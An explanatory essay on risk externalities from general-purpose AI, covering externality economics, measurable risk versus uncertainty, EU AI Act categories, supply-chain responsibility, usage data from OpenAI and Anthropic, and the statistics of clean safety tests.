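# Risk externalities of general-purpose AI: open-ended uses, uncertain harms and the demand for audit

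## What is a risk externality, and what makes an AI system general-purpose?

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity creates for people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. A risk externality is a chance of harm, which outsiders bear whether or not the harm occurs. General-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, creates risk externalities because one model serves a great many purposes. The model's developer does not choose most of those purposes, and some of them endanger people who have never used the model. Estimates of the danger range from minor to catastrophic.

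Economists developed the theory of external costs using cases such as smoke, roads and alcohol, where the damage was easy to see. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) apply it to advanced AI in *Public vs Private Bodies*, writing that developers risk imposing "unpredictable and potentially severe costs on unconsenting third parties". A third party here is anyone affected by a model's use who neither made nor used the model.

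### External costs

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the theory of externalities its classic statement in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He considered a person A who, while providing a paid service to B, also helps or harms other people. For practical reasons, nobody can collect payment from those who benefit or make A compensate those who are harmed.

Factory smoke is the textbook case of an externality. Townspeople pay for extra laundry, extra artificial light and damage to buildings and plants, but none of these costs appears in the factory's accounts. The owner therefore earns a higher return on the last pound invested than society does, and smoky production attracts too much investment. The factory and its customers cannot solve this by changing their contract, because the townspeople are not party to it. Pigou concluded that the state could close the gap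 with a tax, and a tax equal to the external cost is now called a Pigouvian tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) disputed that taxes or liability were the right answer in every such case, but he too used the smoking factory as the standard example.

For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of real people made without their consent. A company supplies an image model and a user makes the picture. The person in the picture suffers the psychological and social harm, though she had no part in their transaction. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate such material. Legislators could ban this use because they already knew about it.

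Some losses to outsiders are not external costs. Pigou considered the complaint that a new production method harms the owners of old machinery, and answered that buyers gain through lower prices whatever the old producers lose. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses work to a cheaper machine suffers a real loss, but not an external cost in Pigou's sense. External effects can also be good. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case of a benefit that its producer cannot charge for, and AI that speeds up research would also provide such benefits. A policy that stopped every risky use would therefore prevent external benefits as well as external costs.

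### Why a seller who bears part of the harm underinvests in safety

Suppose a provider (the company that develops a model and makes it available) has a model that could cause one kind of accident, which would cost outsiders $1 billion. Without safety work, the chance of the accident is 1 percent a year. Each additional $1 million spent on testing and safeguards lowers that chance by less than the previous $1 million did. The provider expects to pay 30 percent of the loss through lawsuits, and the victims bear the rest. The figures are invented.

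| Safety spending per year | Chance of accident per year | Expected harm | Spending plus all expected harm | Spending plus the provider's 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00% | $10.0m | $10.0m | $3.00m |
| $1m | 0.60% | $6.0m | $7.0m | **$2.80m** |
| $2m | 0.40% | $4.0m | $6.0m | $3.20m |
| $3m | 0.25% | $2.5m | **$5.5m** | $3.75m |
| $4m | 0.20% | $2.0m | $6.0m | $4.60m |

Spending $3 million on safety is best for society as a whole, but the provider does best by spending $1 million. Let *s* be safety spending, *p(s)* the chance of an accident, *L* the loss and *b* the share of the loss that the provider bears. The expected cost to society is *s + p(s)L*, while the expected cost to the provider is only *s + b·p(s)L*. To minimize its own cost, the provider stops spending once another dollar of safety prevents less than 1/*b* dollars of expected harm, here about $3.33. The second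 million would prevent $2 million of harm and the third $1.5 million, so both are worth spending for society but fall short of the provider's threshold. If the provider's share fell to 20 percent, it would spend nothing on safety.

A provider that cares about victims or its reputation will do better than this, but other pressures weaken its incentive to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Finally, a catastrophe could cost more than the firm owns. An article in Lawfare names this "judgment-proof problem" as one reason leading AI firms invest too little in safety.

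### Harm to users, harm to others and harm that has not happened

AI products can also harm the people who use them. Economists speak of an internality when a harm falls on the user, who did not take it into account when choosing to use the product. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show the difference from an externality in a model of a household deciding whether to buy an AI product. Slightly simplified, the household's well-being is

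*v = y + (u − i² − p)·I − e²*

Here *y* is income, *u* is the usefulness of the product and *p* is its price. The term *i²* is the harm the household expects from its own use, *e²* is the harm it expects from other people's use, and *I* is 1 if the household buys and 0 if it does not. If the household does not buy, everything in the bracket drops out, including *i²*, but the household still faces *e²*, which grows with the number of other users.

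Harm that a user foresees and accepts when buying a product is part of the transaction. It becomes an internality when manipulation or a bias leads the user to overlook it. Companion apps may be an example. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use them and that a small minority of those users appear to become lonelier. A clear warning might help such a user choose differently, but it would not help the woman in the faked picture, because she had no choice to make.

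Outsiders can bear a cost before anything goes wrong. A piece on insurance published by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an owner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the houses next door, but the owner gets no reward for that protection and so invests too little in it. An owner who does not make the house fire-resistant exposes the neighbours to danger even though most years pass without a fire. The neighbours would pay something to remove that danger, and that amount is a cost to them whether or not a fire occurs.

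A clean record is weak evidence that a provider is careful. In the invented example, a provider that spent nothing on safety would still have a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, while one that spent $3 million a year would have a chance of about 98 percent. An observer who saw no accidents in that time could hardly tell the two apart, although the first provider had imposed four times the risk.

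### Measurable risk and uncertainty

The table has a column of probabilities, but nobody knows these for most of the serious harms that people fear from AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and called the rest "uncertainty". This distinction was central to his account of business.

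An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives examples of measurable risk. We can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate whether a particular building will burn, but it can use records of many buildings to estimate how many will, and so turn each owner's possible loss into a fixed cost. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting, and they include the loss in the price as they do the cost of labour. The book reserves "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar cases.

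Knight conceded that people facing a single decision still put a number on their opinion and act on it as they would on any other probability. That may be good enough for the person deciding, but it is a weaker basis for putting someone else in danger, since that person has no reason to accept the provider's guess and no record to check it against.

Later writers draw finer distinctions. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, describes "bounded uncertainty", in which a probability is known only to lie within a range, such as 1 to 10 percent. He also separates Knightian uncertainty, where people can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, from ignorance, where they cannot even name the kinds of harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, place the most advanced AI in the category of ignorance. They contrast it with a new drug. Regulators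 may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. With advanced AI, they argue, nobody has yet thought of some of the events that should be considered.

The term "deep uncertainty" covers all these states, in which the possible outcomes, their probabilities or both are unknown or disputed. Not every harm from AI is deeply uncertain. Faked intimate images are familiar, and better records could bring them close to Knight's measurable risk, though Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are still limited. Sunstein notes that as knowledge grows, ignorance can become uncertainty, and uncertainty can become risk. The "risk" in "risk externality" has its ordinary, wider meaning and includes dangers nobody can yet measure.

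### General-purpose AI and the people along the chain

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, an AI model counts as general-purpose if it has broad abilities and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other firms can build it into many products. A general-purpose AI *system* is what people use, and it combines a model with other parts, such as a chat window and filters. Narrow AI, by contrast, is made for one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The boundary is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks within biology.

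A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. For an ordinary AI system, the EU AI Act takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, and it defines foreseeable misuse as a departure from that purpose. This works well for software that reads X-rays, but for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and discusses chemistry, the distinction between use and misuse has to be based on something else.

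Several people or organisations often stand between a model and the person it harms. With a tool for sorting job applications, for example, a provider trains a language model, a software firm builds the tool on top of it, an employer buys the tool, and a recruiter reads its rankings. The software firm and the employer are both deployers in the broad sense, since each uses the model in a product or a process, though the Act calls the software firm a "downstream provider". The recruiter is the user, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last is the bystander, or third party.

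The chain can also be shorter. Someone who makes a fake picture of a classmate at home is a user but not a deployer under the Act, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity. In the longer chain, responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for that.

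### Audit and evaluation

Bystanders cannot see how carefully a provider has worked. In the example above, nobody outside the company would know whether it had spent $1 million or $3 million on safety. Developers of real models know what safety problems came up in training and how the models did on internal tests, but much of that information stays inside the company.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a team might send an image model a thousand requests for sexual pictures of real people and count how many it fulfils. An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against a standard. In this case, an auditor would ask whether the company ran the test it had promised, tested the version it later released, and met the limit in its own policy. The auditor may use the evaluation as evidence or repeat it. A company can audit itself, but an audit is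 independent only if the auditor is an outsider with no stake in the result. People often call an independent audit a "third-party audit", where "third party" means the auditor, not the victim.

Stein and colleagues, who rank industries by how much their risks warrant public auditors, use "audit" broadly to include evaluations, inspections and monitoring. They divide the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can do each part. A narrower meaning is useful because a company can misreport a sound evaluation or report honestly on a test that measured the wrong thing.

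An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and for general-purpose AI someone has to write it without a complete list of uses or an agreed estimate of the harm to outsiders. A tax has a similar problem. Guerreiro and colleagues find that it fails when developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers believe.

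## Why can nobody list the uses in advance?

The maker of software for reading X-rays can write down what the software is for before selling it, but the provider of a general-purpose model cannot, because other people decide most of its uses after its release. Users choose the tasks, and some discover abilities the provider never tested for. Other firms connect the model to new tools, train it further and build it into their own products. If the provider has published the model itself, anyone can alter a copy.

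### The user sets the task

The developer of a narrow AI tool has to decide what it will do before building it. To build a tool that predicts burglaries, for instance, a developer must choose the records it learns from, define a correct prediction and measure how often the tool makes one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that this work made questions of safety part of building the tool. The work also gave researchers a fixed task to study, and evidence about predictive policing built up.

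A police officer can ask a general-purpose model, in ordinary language, for a summary of a witness statement, and a minute later ask it which of two witnesses is more believable. The same software answers both requests, but nobody designed, measured or approved the second use. The policing paper goes too far in concluding that better design could not restore the old conditions for safety, since a police force can still define a task, test the model on closed cases and forbid all other uses. However, the force can now start using the model without taking any of these steps.

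A model sold for one purpose may still be used for others. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on an adapted version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, so anyone with access to it could use GPT-3's full range of abilities.

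### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Developers train a language model to predict text from an enormous variety of sources, rather than choosing its abilities one by one. They track progress with the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts on average. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models, while particular abilities can appear suddenly.

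Both can be true because the loss is an average over many kinds of text:

*L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …*

Here *L₁* is the loss on one kind of text and *w₁* is that kind's share of all the text. Suppose sums with three-digit numbers make up a millionth of the text. If the loss on those sums fell by 5 units, the average would fall by only 0.000005, and a developer watching the average would not notice the change.

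GPT-3 shows how sharp such a change can be. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Part of the jump may come from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every digit is correct. If errors in the digits were independent, accuracies of 20, 43 and 93 percent on each of three digits would produce scores of about 1, 8 and 80 percent. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the small versions' scores would have had little reason to expect the full model's.

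An ability can also exist for some time before anyone notices it. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of what it can do, because an ability shows only when someone gives the model an input that calls for it. They tested language models on two tasks that developers did not usually give them. The first was recommending products or films, and larger models did this better, with little preparation. The second was predicting whether criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. The researchers thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it to show how a harmful ability could develop unnoticed.

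OpenAI had the same experience with GPT-3. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* cites Dario Amodei, the company's former vice president of research. During training, the company discovered that the model could speak Italian and write Python code. It learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that even developers often cannot predict how and why models gain new abilities, and that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

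### Tools and further training

On its own, a language model only produces text. Other software can treat that text as an instruction, pass it to a search engine, a payment service or a computer's command line, and feed the result back to the model, repeating this until the job is done. People call this combination an agent. A model that could only explain how to book a flight can then book one, and its provider may have tested it before anyone wrote the booking tool.

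Testing each tool separately would not show everything an agent can do, since it can use several at once. With ten optional tools, there are 1,023 ways to connect at least one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that evidence from one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered, so evaluators should test the system people actually use.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A firm trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or medical notes, and the model gets better at that kind of work. Ganguli and colleagues warned that making fine-tuning widely available greatly broadens what models can do and makes their behaviour harder to predict or constrain.

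### What each company in the chain can see

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the companies behind an AI product into providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. An integrator builds the model into a product and decides what the product is for. Suppose a fine-tuner adapts a model to medical language, an integrator turns it into a tool for summarizing patient notes, and a hospital buys the tool. After a few months, nurses start using the summaries to decide which patients to call back first. The integrator never planned for this use, and the provider hadn't planned for medical use at all.

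The hospital knows what the nurses are doing but not how the provider trained the model, and the provider may see nothing of the hospital except requests that arrive through another firm's account. According to Teichmann, the EU AI Act has the provider document the model's design and limits for the integrator, who then writes instructions for the deployer. Logs and incident reports can carry information back up this chain, but they mostly help to explain what has already gone wrong.

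A provider that runs a model on its own computers can examine requests and cut off a customer. It loses both powers when it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model's parameters. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and pass on the result. The EU AI Act supports open release for its contribution to research and innovation, and it relaxes some of the provider's duties. Teichmann explains that the provider no longer has direct control, so the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. This makes sense when the deployer is an identifiable organisation such as a hospital, but it does little for people harmed by someone who downloaded the model anonymously.

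### One ability, many uses

The effects of a model's ability to find flaws in software depend heavily on the setting. Suppose a visitor types a name and a program copies it into a space meant for 64 characters without checking the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take over the machine. A model that is good at reading code can point to the faulty line and explain the danger.

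| Who asks the model | What happens next | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| The program's author, before release | The author corrects the line | Everyone who later relies on the program is safer |
| A bank that already runs the program | The bank blocks long names and tells the author | The bank's customers are safer, while other users stay exposed until a correction comes out |
| The author, after release | The author publishes a correction, and attackers compare it with the old version to locate the flaw | People who update are safer, and people who do not are in more danger than before |
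| A criminal | The criminal breaks into a hospital that has not updated | Patients miss treatment |

The request and the answer could be identical in all four rows. The provider cannot tell from the code alone who owns the program or what the person asking will do next. Even the author's well-meant correction puts some outsiders at risk. The amount of harm depends on how quickly people install updates and whether the hospital keeps backups.

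An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, recovery efforts concentrated on them and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. In the software example, the model's ability to read code is one of several causes, but without it the model would have been no help to the criminal.

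Removing the ability would also take it away from the author and the bank. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example from property law in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. Some old American deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. Training a model never to produce racist language may make it useless for finding those clauses.

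### Products with an intended purpose

Product safety law usually avoids this problem by starting from what the maker says the product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate the European approach with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground. Fabrics for roads and dams have to meet different European standards, even if the material is identical. EU rules on in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood, define a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims.

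Consumer law works in a similar way. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. The difference would not have mattered to most buyers, but the seller had sold this pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them.

A tester can use a product's stated purpose to decide what to measure and how good the result must be. If a manufacturer claims that a blood test detects a certain disease, a laboratory can run it on samples from people with and without the disease, count the false positives and false negatives, and compare them with a limit. No single set of samples or error rate can cover a chatbot that discusses blood results among thousands of other subjects.

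### Why the EU AI Act needed a second category

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, applied this product approach to AI. It treated systems as high-risk if they were meant for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit or examining asylum claims. The purpose then determined how the provider had to test the system, how accurate it had to be and how long records had to be kept. Boine and Rolnick note that, under the draft, testing did not have to go beyond what the intended purpose required. That suits a program for sorting job applications, but a model with no particular purpose gave the provider no basis for classifying its risk or working out these requirements.

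Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. Yet GPT-3 had come out ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick blame the omission on the Commission's decision to keep the approach of its February 2020 policy paper, which reflected an older debate about biased statistical software.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious. That December, the member states' governments added general-purpose systems to their version of the law, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for "foundation models", a closely related term. The subject was still an open issue at the fifth round of talks, according to a note from the Council of the EU. Writing during the talks, Boine and Rolnick compared the additions to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

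The final Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A provider therefore has duties as soon as it puts a sufficiently general model on the market, even if nobody has named a use for it. Heavier duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", and one trigger is training a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can calculate the number of operations without knowing anything about its future customers, although that number is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

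Intended purpose still matters for finished systems. An employer could use an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, and it is then unclear whether the chatbot is a high-risk system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user, not the provider, defines the purpose of such a tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification instead on how the provider presents the tool. If the instructions, terms and advertising describe a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

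Under this approach, a provider that cannot list every use can still list the uses it rules out, but an employer can ignore those exclusions. The Act deals with this by giving the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment tool could take on those duties even if it lacks the staff to carry them out. The rules for listed high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027.

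### How open is the list?

The list of uses is less open than it can seem, because a model has a limited range of abilities and most new requests are variations on old ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a task that is new to the user may still closely resemble material from the model's training. Someone who asks for a wedding speech in the form of a weather forecast has found a new use for the model, but the request probably relies on abilities the model already has.

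A small set of abilities can have a very large number of uses. Suppose a model has 20 abilities and each use combines three of them. That gives 1,140 combinations, and if each can occur in 500 settings, there are 570,000 uses. An evaluator could work through all the abilities, but checking every use would take too long.

Regulators have taken a similar shortcut. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. For cybersecurity, an evaluator can run laboratory tests of abilities such as finding software flaws. Threats to fundamental rights are harder to test for this way because they depend more on what an employer, a school or a police force does with the model's answers.

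A list of abilities would also miss harm from things a model does badly. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. It argues that such systems always produce some response, but that judging whether the response is useful requires knowledge of the context. The uses it suggests, which are entertainment, artistic inspiration, programming help and spam, are far too few for current models, but its point about context still holds. A model may be poor at judging whether a witness is truthful, but an officer can still ask it and act on the answer.

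An incomplete list can still be useful if somebody keeps it up to date. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones. But it can only add uses that someone has noticed, which is one reason it matters to know how people use these models.

### Should regulators control models or uses?

Those who favour rules for models start from the fact that a provider's choices about training, safeguards and access affect every product that uses its model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, observes that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. If the provider leaves a fault in the model, a thousand such companies may each have to find it, and perhaps none can fix it.

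In theory, customers could solve this themselves by refusing to buy a model without guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five developers supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation and the terms date from 2023, but they show that buyers' legal duties did not automatically lead sellers to offer assurances.

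Misuse is another argument for rules on models. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, and also banning the use of AI to do it would not deter a criminal who expects not to be caught. A safeguard in the model might stop that person even if the police never identify them.

The case for regulating uses is that harm happens in particular settings, and the people in those settings know most about them. The Knight Institute essay argues that testing a model well is not enough to prevent harm once it is in use. Its example is long chatbot conversations, which can weaken the effects of safety training in ways developers did not expect. Terms of service do not solve this. The essay notes that car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when a contract forbids it.

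Critics of model-level rules add that restrictions can block valuable work while preventing little harm, as the example of the property deeds suggests. The Knight Institute paper finds many of these criticisms compelling, although its stated aim is to structure the debate rather than settle it. It recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own use cases, and that governments bring in outside experts instead of leaving the job to developers and deployers.

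Much of the disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. When an employer uses a tool to rank job applicants, the employer is easy to identify, knows who applied and can check whether the rankings are fair. The provider knows none of this, so a rule about the use is likely to work better. When the harm comes from finding software flaws, the dangerous user is hiding, and the provider may be the only law-abiding party able to intervene before the break-in. A rule about the model then has a clear advantage, but only while the provider controls access. Once the weights are public, regulators can no longer rely on the provider to stop anyone, and hospitals have to depend on their own defences. The best place to intervene therefore depends on which ability is involved and how the provider releases the model, which supports having both kinds of rule.

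### Duties when the context is unknown

Raman and colleagues ask what companies can reasonably owe the public when nobody yet knows how people will use a model. They focus on fairness, which they believe depends, like safety, on how people use a model and not on the model alone. They therefore propose duties to collect and disclose information that would let people act once the context is known. They do not prescribe a result, such as a rule that a model must select applicants from each group at a rate at least 80 percent of any other group's.

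Providers would have to study how their training decisions affect bias in later products, and disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields. When a recruitment tool discriminates, the cause may lie in the original model, in the fine-tuning or in how the employer uses the rankings, and each company can blame the others. Disclosure would help investigators find the cause. It would also reveal when many products share one model, which could expose the same person to the same bias when applying for a job, a flat and a college place.

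Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, how it stores and personalizes conversations, and which social groups its users belong to. They would also test it before and after release, using real and artificial data, and outsiders would do some of the testing. Tests before release depend on guesses about what users will do. Reports after release can reveal uses that nobody guessed, but only if someone recognizes the harm. A job applicant whom a tool has wrongly ranked last may never find out.

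These duties have drawbacks. Collecting data about users' group membership could expose noncitizens or queer people to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues would let companies share such data only with auditors and public agencies. They also acknowledge that US federal agencies have struggled to catalogue their own uses of AI, as a 2020 executive order required. They also say that extending this requirement to private companies would raise further practical and legal problems. The provider of a model with public weights could not list every deployer even if the law required it, because people can copy the model and pass it on without telling anyone.

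## What do a billion users do with it, and why do rare uses matter?

Regulators can only list the uses they have noticed, and the companies that run AI models are in the best position to notice them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish summaries of how people use their products. Most of that use is ordinary, such as asking for advice, explanations, documents and code. The summaries contain much less information about a use that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Yet if a billion people each had one conversation, that use would involve about 10,000 of them.

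### How many users there are

OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). CTV News reported that the count included the programming tool Codex and a workplace product as well as ChatGPT. The quoted announcement did not specify how recently a user had to be active. Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion users a week.

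These figures may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a study that OpenAI published with academic researchers in September 2025. For that study, OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts, or who deleted their cookies and came back, could be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the number of distinct people, but a round billion is accurate enough for the arithmetic in this section.

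User growth also affects how to read percentages. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If it counted them the same way in September, the total had grown by a third since February, so a use whose share of users had fallen by a quarter would still involve as many people.

### What people ask for

OpenAI's regular usage data come from a sample of messages that people sent on its individual plans between July 2024 and September 2026. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding help accounts for 4.6 percent. The share of requests related to work has dropped from 51.6 to 32.2 percent (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

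OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. For example, a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex is no longer counted. The figures therefore do not show that people have stopped using AI for work.

Anthropic has seen a similar shift among users of its model, Claude. For its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February, drawn from the Claude.ai website and the API, which other firms use to connect Claude to their software. An automatic classifier matched each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation.

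The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19 percent three months later. Some coding moved to the API. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and newer, more casual users asked about sport, products and home repairs. Much of the wider spread of tasks therefore came from changes in who used the website and when, rather than from new uses.

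API use became more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks rising from 28 percent of traffic in August 2025 to 33 percent in February 2026. Anthropic also describes API concentration as "roughly flat", apparently comparing February with November. People are less likely to supervise each step when they use Claude through the API. Some API workflows at least doubled their share in three months, including automated trading and sales outreach, such as writing unsolicited emails. Both affect people who have not chosen to use Claude.

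In its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and found that usage varied with the calendar. Personal conversations rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from a single week in February would have missed that surge and any mistakes the model made in those conversations.

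Anthropic also began sorting conversations on its chat and office products by what they produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. But the same kind of output can be produced in very different ways. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, took a single human prompt. A mistake is more likely to survive in the single-prompt session if nobody reads the result before publishing it.

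### Are people still finding new uses?

Use seems to keep expanding. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of 0.1 percent of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users were sending 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes employees using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and sometimes making those tasks a regular part of their work.

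The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a user had ever tried, and that total cannot fall. A task counted as new if that user had not tried it before, even if millions of other people had.

The March Economic Index, however, suggests that users as a whole are finding few new kinds of work for Claude. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and far fewer tasks were new than in the previous report. By then, Anthropic had seen Claude perform at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, and that estimate had barely changed in three months. If people were constantly finding new kinds of work for the model, the estimate should have risen faster.

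However, a study with a fixed list of categories cannot discover a use that is missing from the list. OpenAI's June study had 53 categories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) has 165 categories of work activity and covers nearly 100 countries, but the same limit applies. Its category for developing marketing content could include both a bakery's advertisement and the sales page of a fraudulent investment scheme, although only the sales page endangers its readers.

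The classifier can also choose a category that is too broad. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they used AI for. They compared the answers with measures based on chat logs and concluded that those measures tend to place too many conversations in generic activities that span many occupations. A request to edit a text, for example, may not show whether the text is a school newsletter or the safety instructions for a crane.

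The usage data therefore support a modest version of the claim that uses are open-ended. Most people ask for familiar kinds of help, and the common kinds change slowly enough for a regulator to track. But the risk to outsiders depends largely on the purposes and settings behind each kind of request, and the data do not show how many of these there are.

### Which uses the studies leave out

Privacy rules keep some of the rarest uses out of study results. To avoid exposing individuals, Anthropic's system describes groups of similar conversations and omits groups that come from too few accounts. Suppose a study samples a million conversations and reports only groups of at least 100. A use that occurs in one conversation in 20,000 would appear about 50 times and be left out. In a billion conversations, the same use would occur 50,000 times. A lower threshold would reveal more uses but make the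 people involved easier to recognize.

OpenAI's June study excluded banned accounts and users under 18. These choices are sensible for a study of ordinary adoption, but they remove many of the people most likely to have misused the model and an age group that may be especially vulnerable, so finding no dangerous uses would not be reassuring. A company can study banned accounts separately, and its security staff have good reason to do so, but nobody could calculate a rate of misuse from those cases alone.

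No company can sample conversations with an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Such a model might appeal to a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers, or to a criminal who wants to avoid being watched. These conversations could therefore differ a great deal from those on ChatGPT or Claude, and a larger sample of ChatGPT or Claude conversations would not correct for the difference.

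### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Evaluators can look for dangerous behaviour before anyone encounters it, but a clean result is less reassuring at this scale than it sounds. Suppose they run 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the kinds of requests people make, and the model never fails. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the evaluators cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence:

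*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. If a billion people each made one such request, failures at that rate would affect about 300,000 of them.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | People affected if a billion each try once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
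| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit. The true failure rate could be far lower or even zero, and the tests are not enough to tell which. A failure can also be anything from a rude answer to working instructions for a weapon, so 300,000 failures might cause little harm or a great deal.

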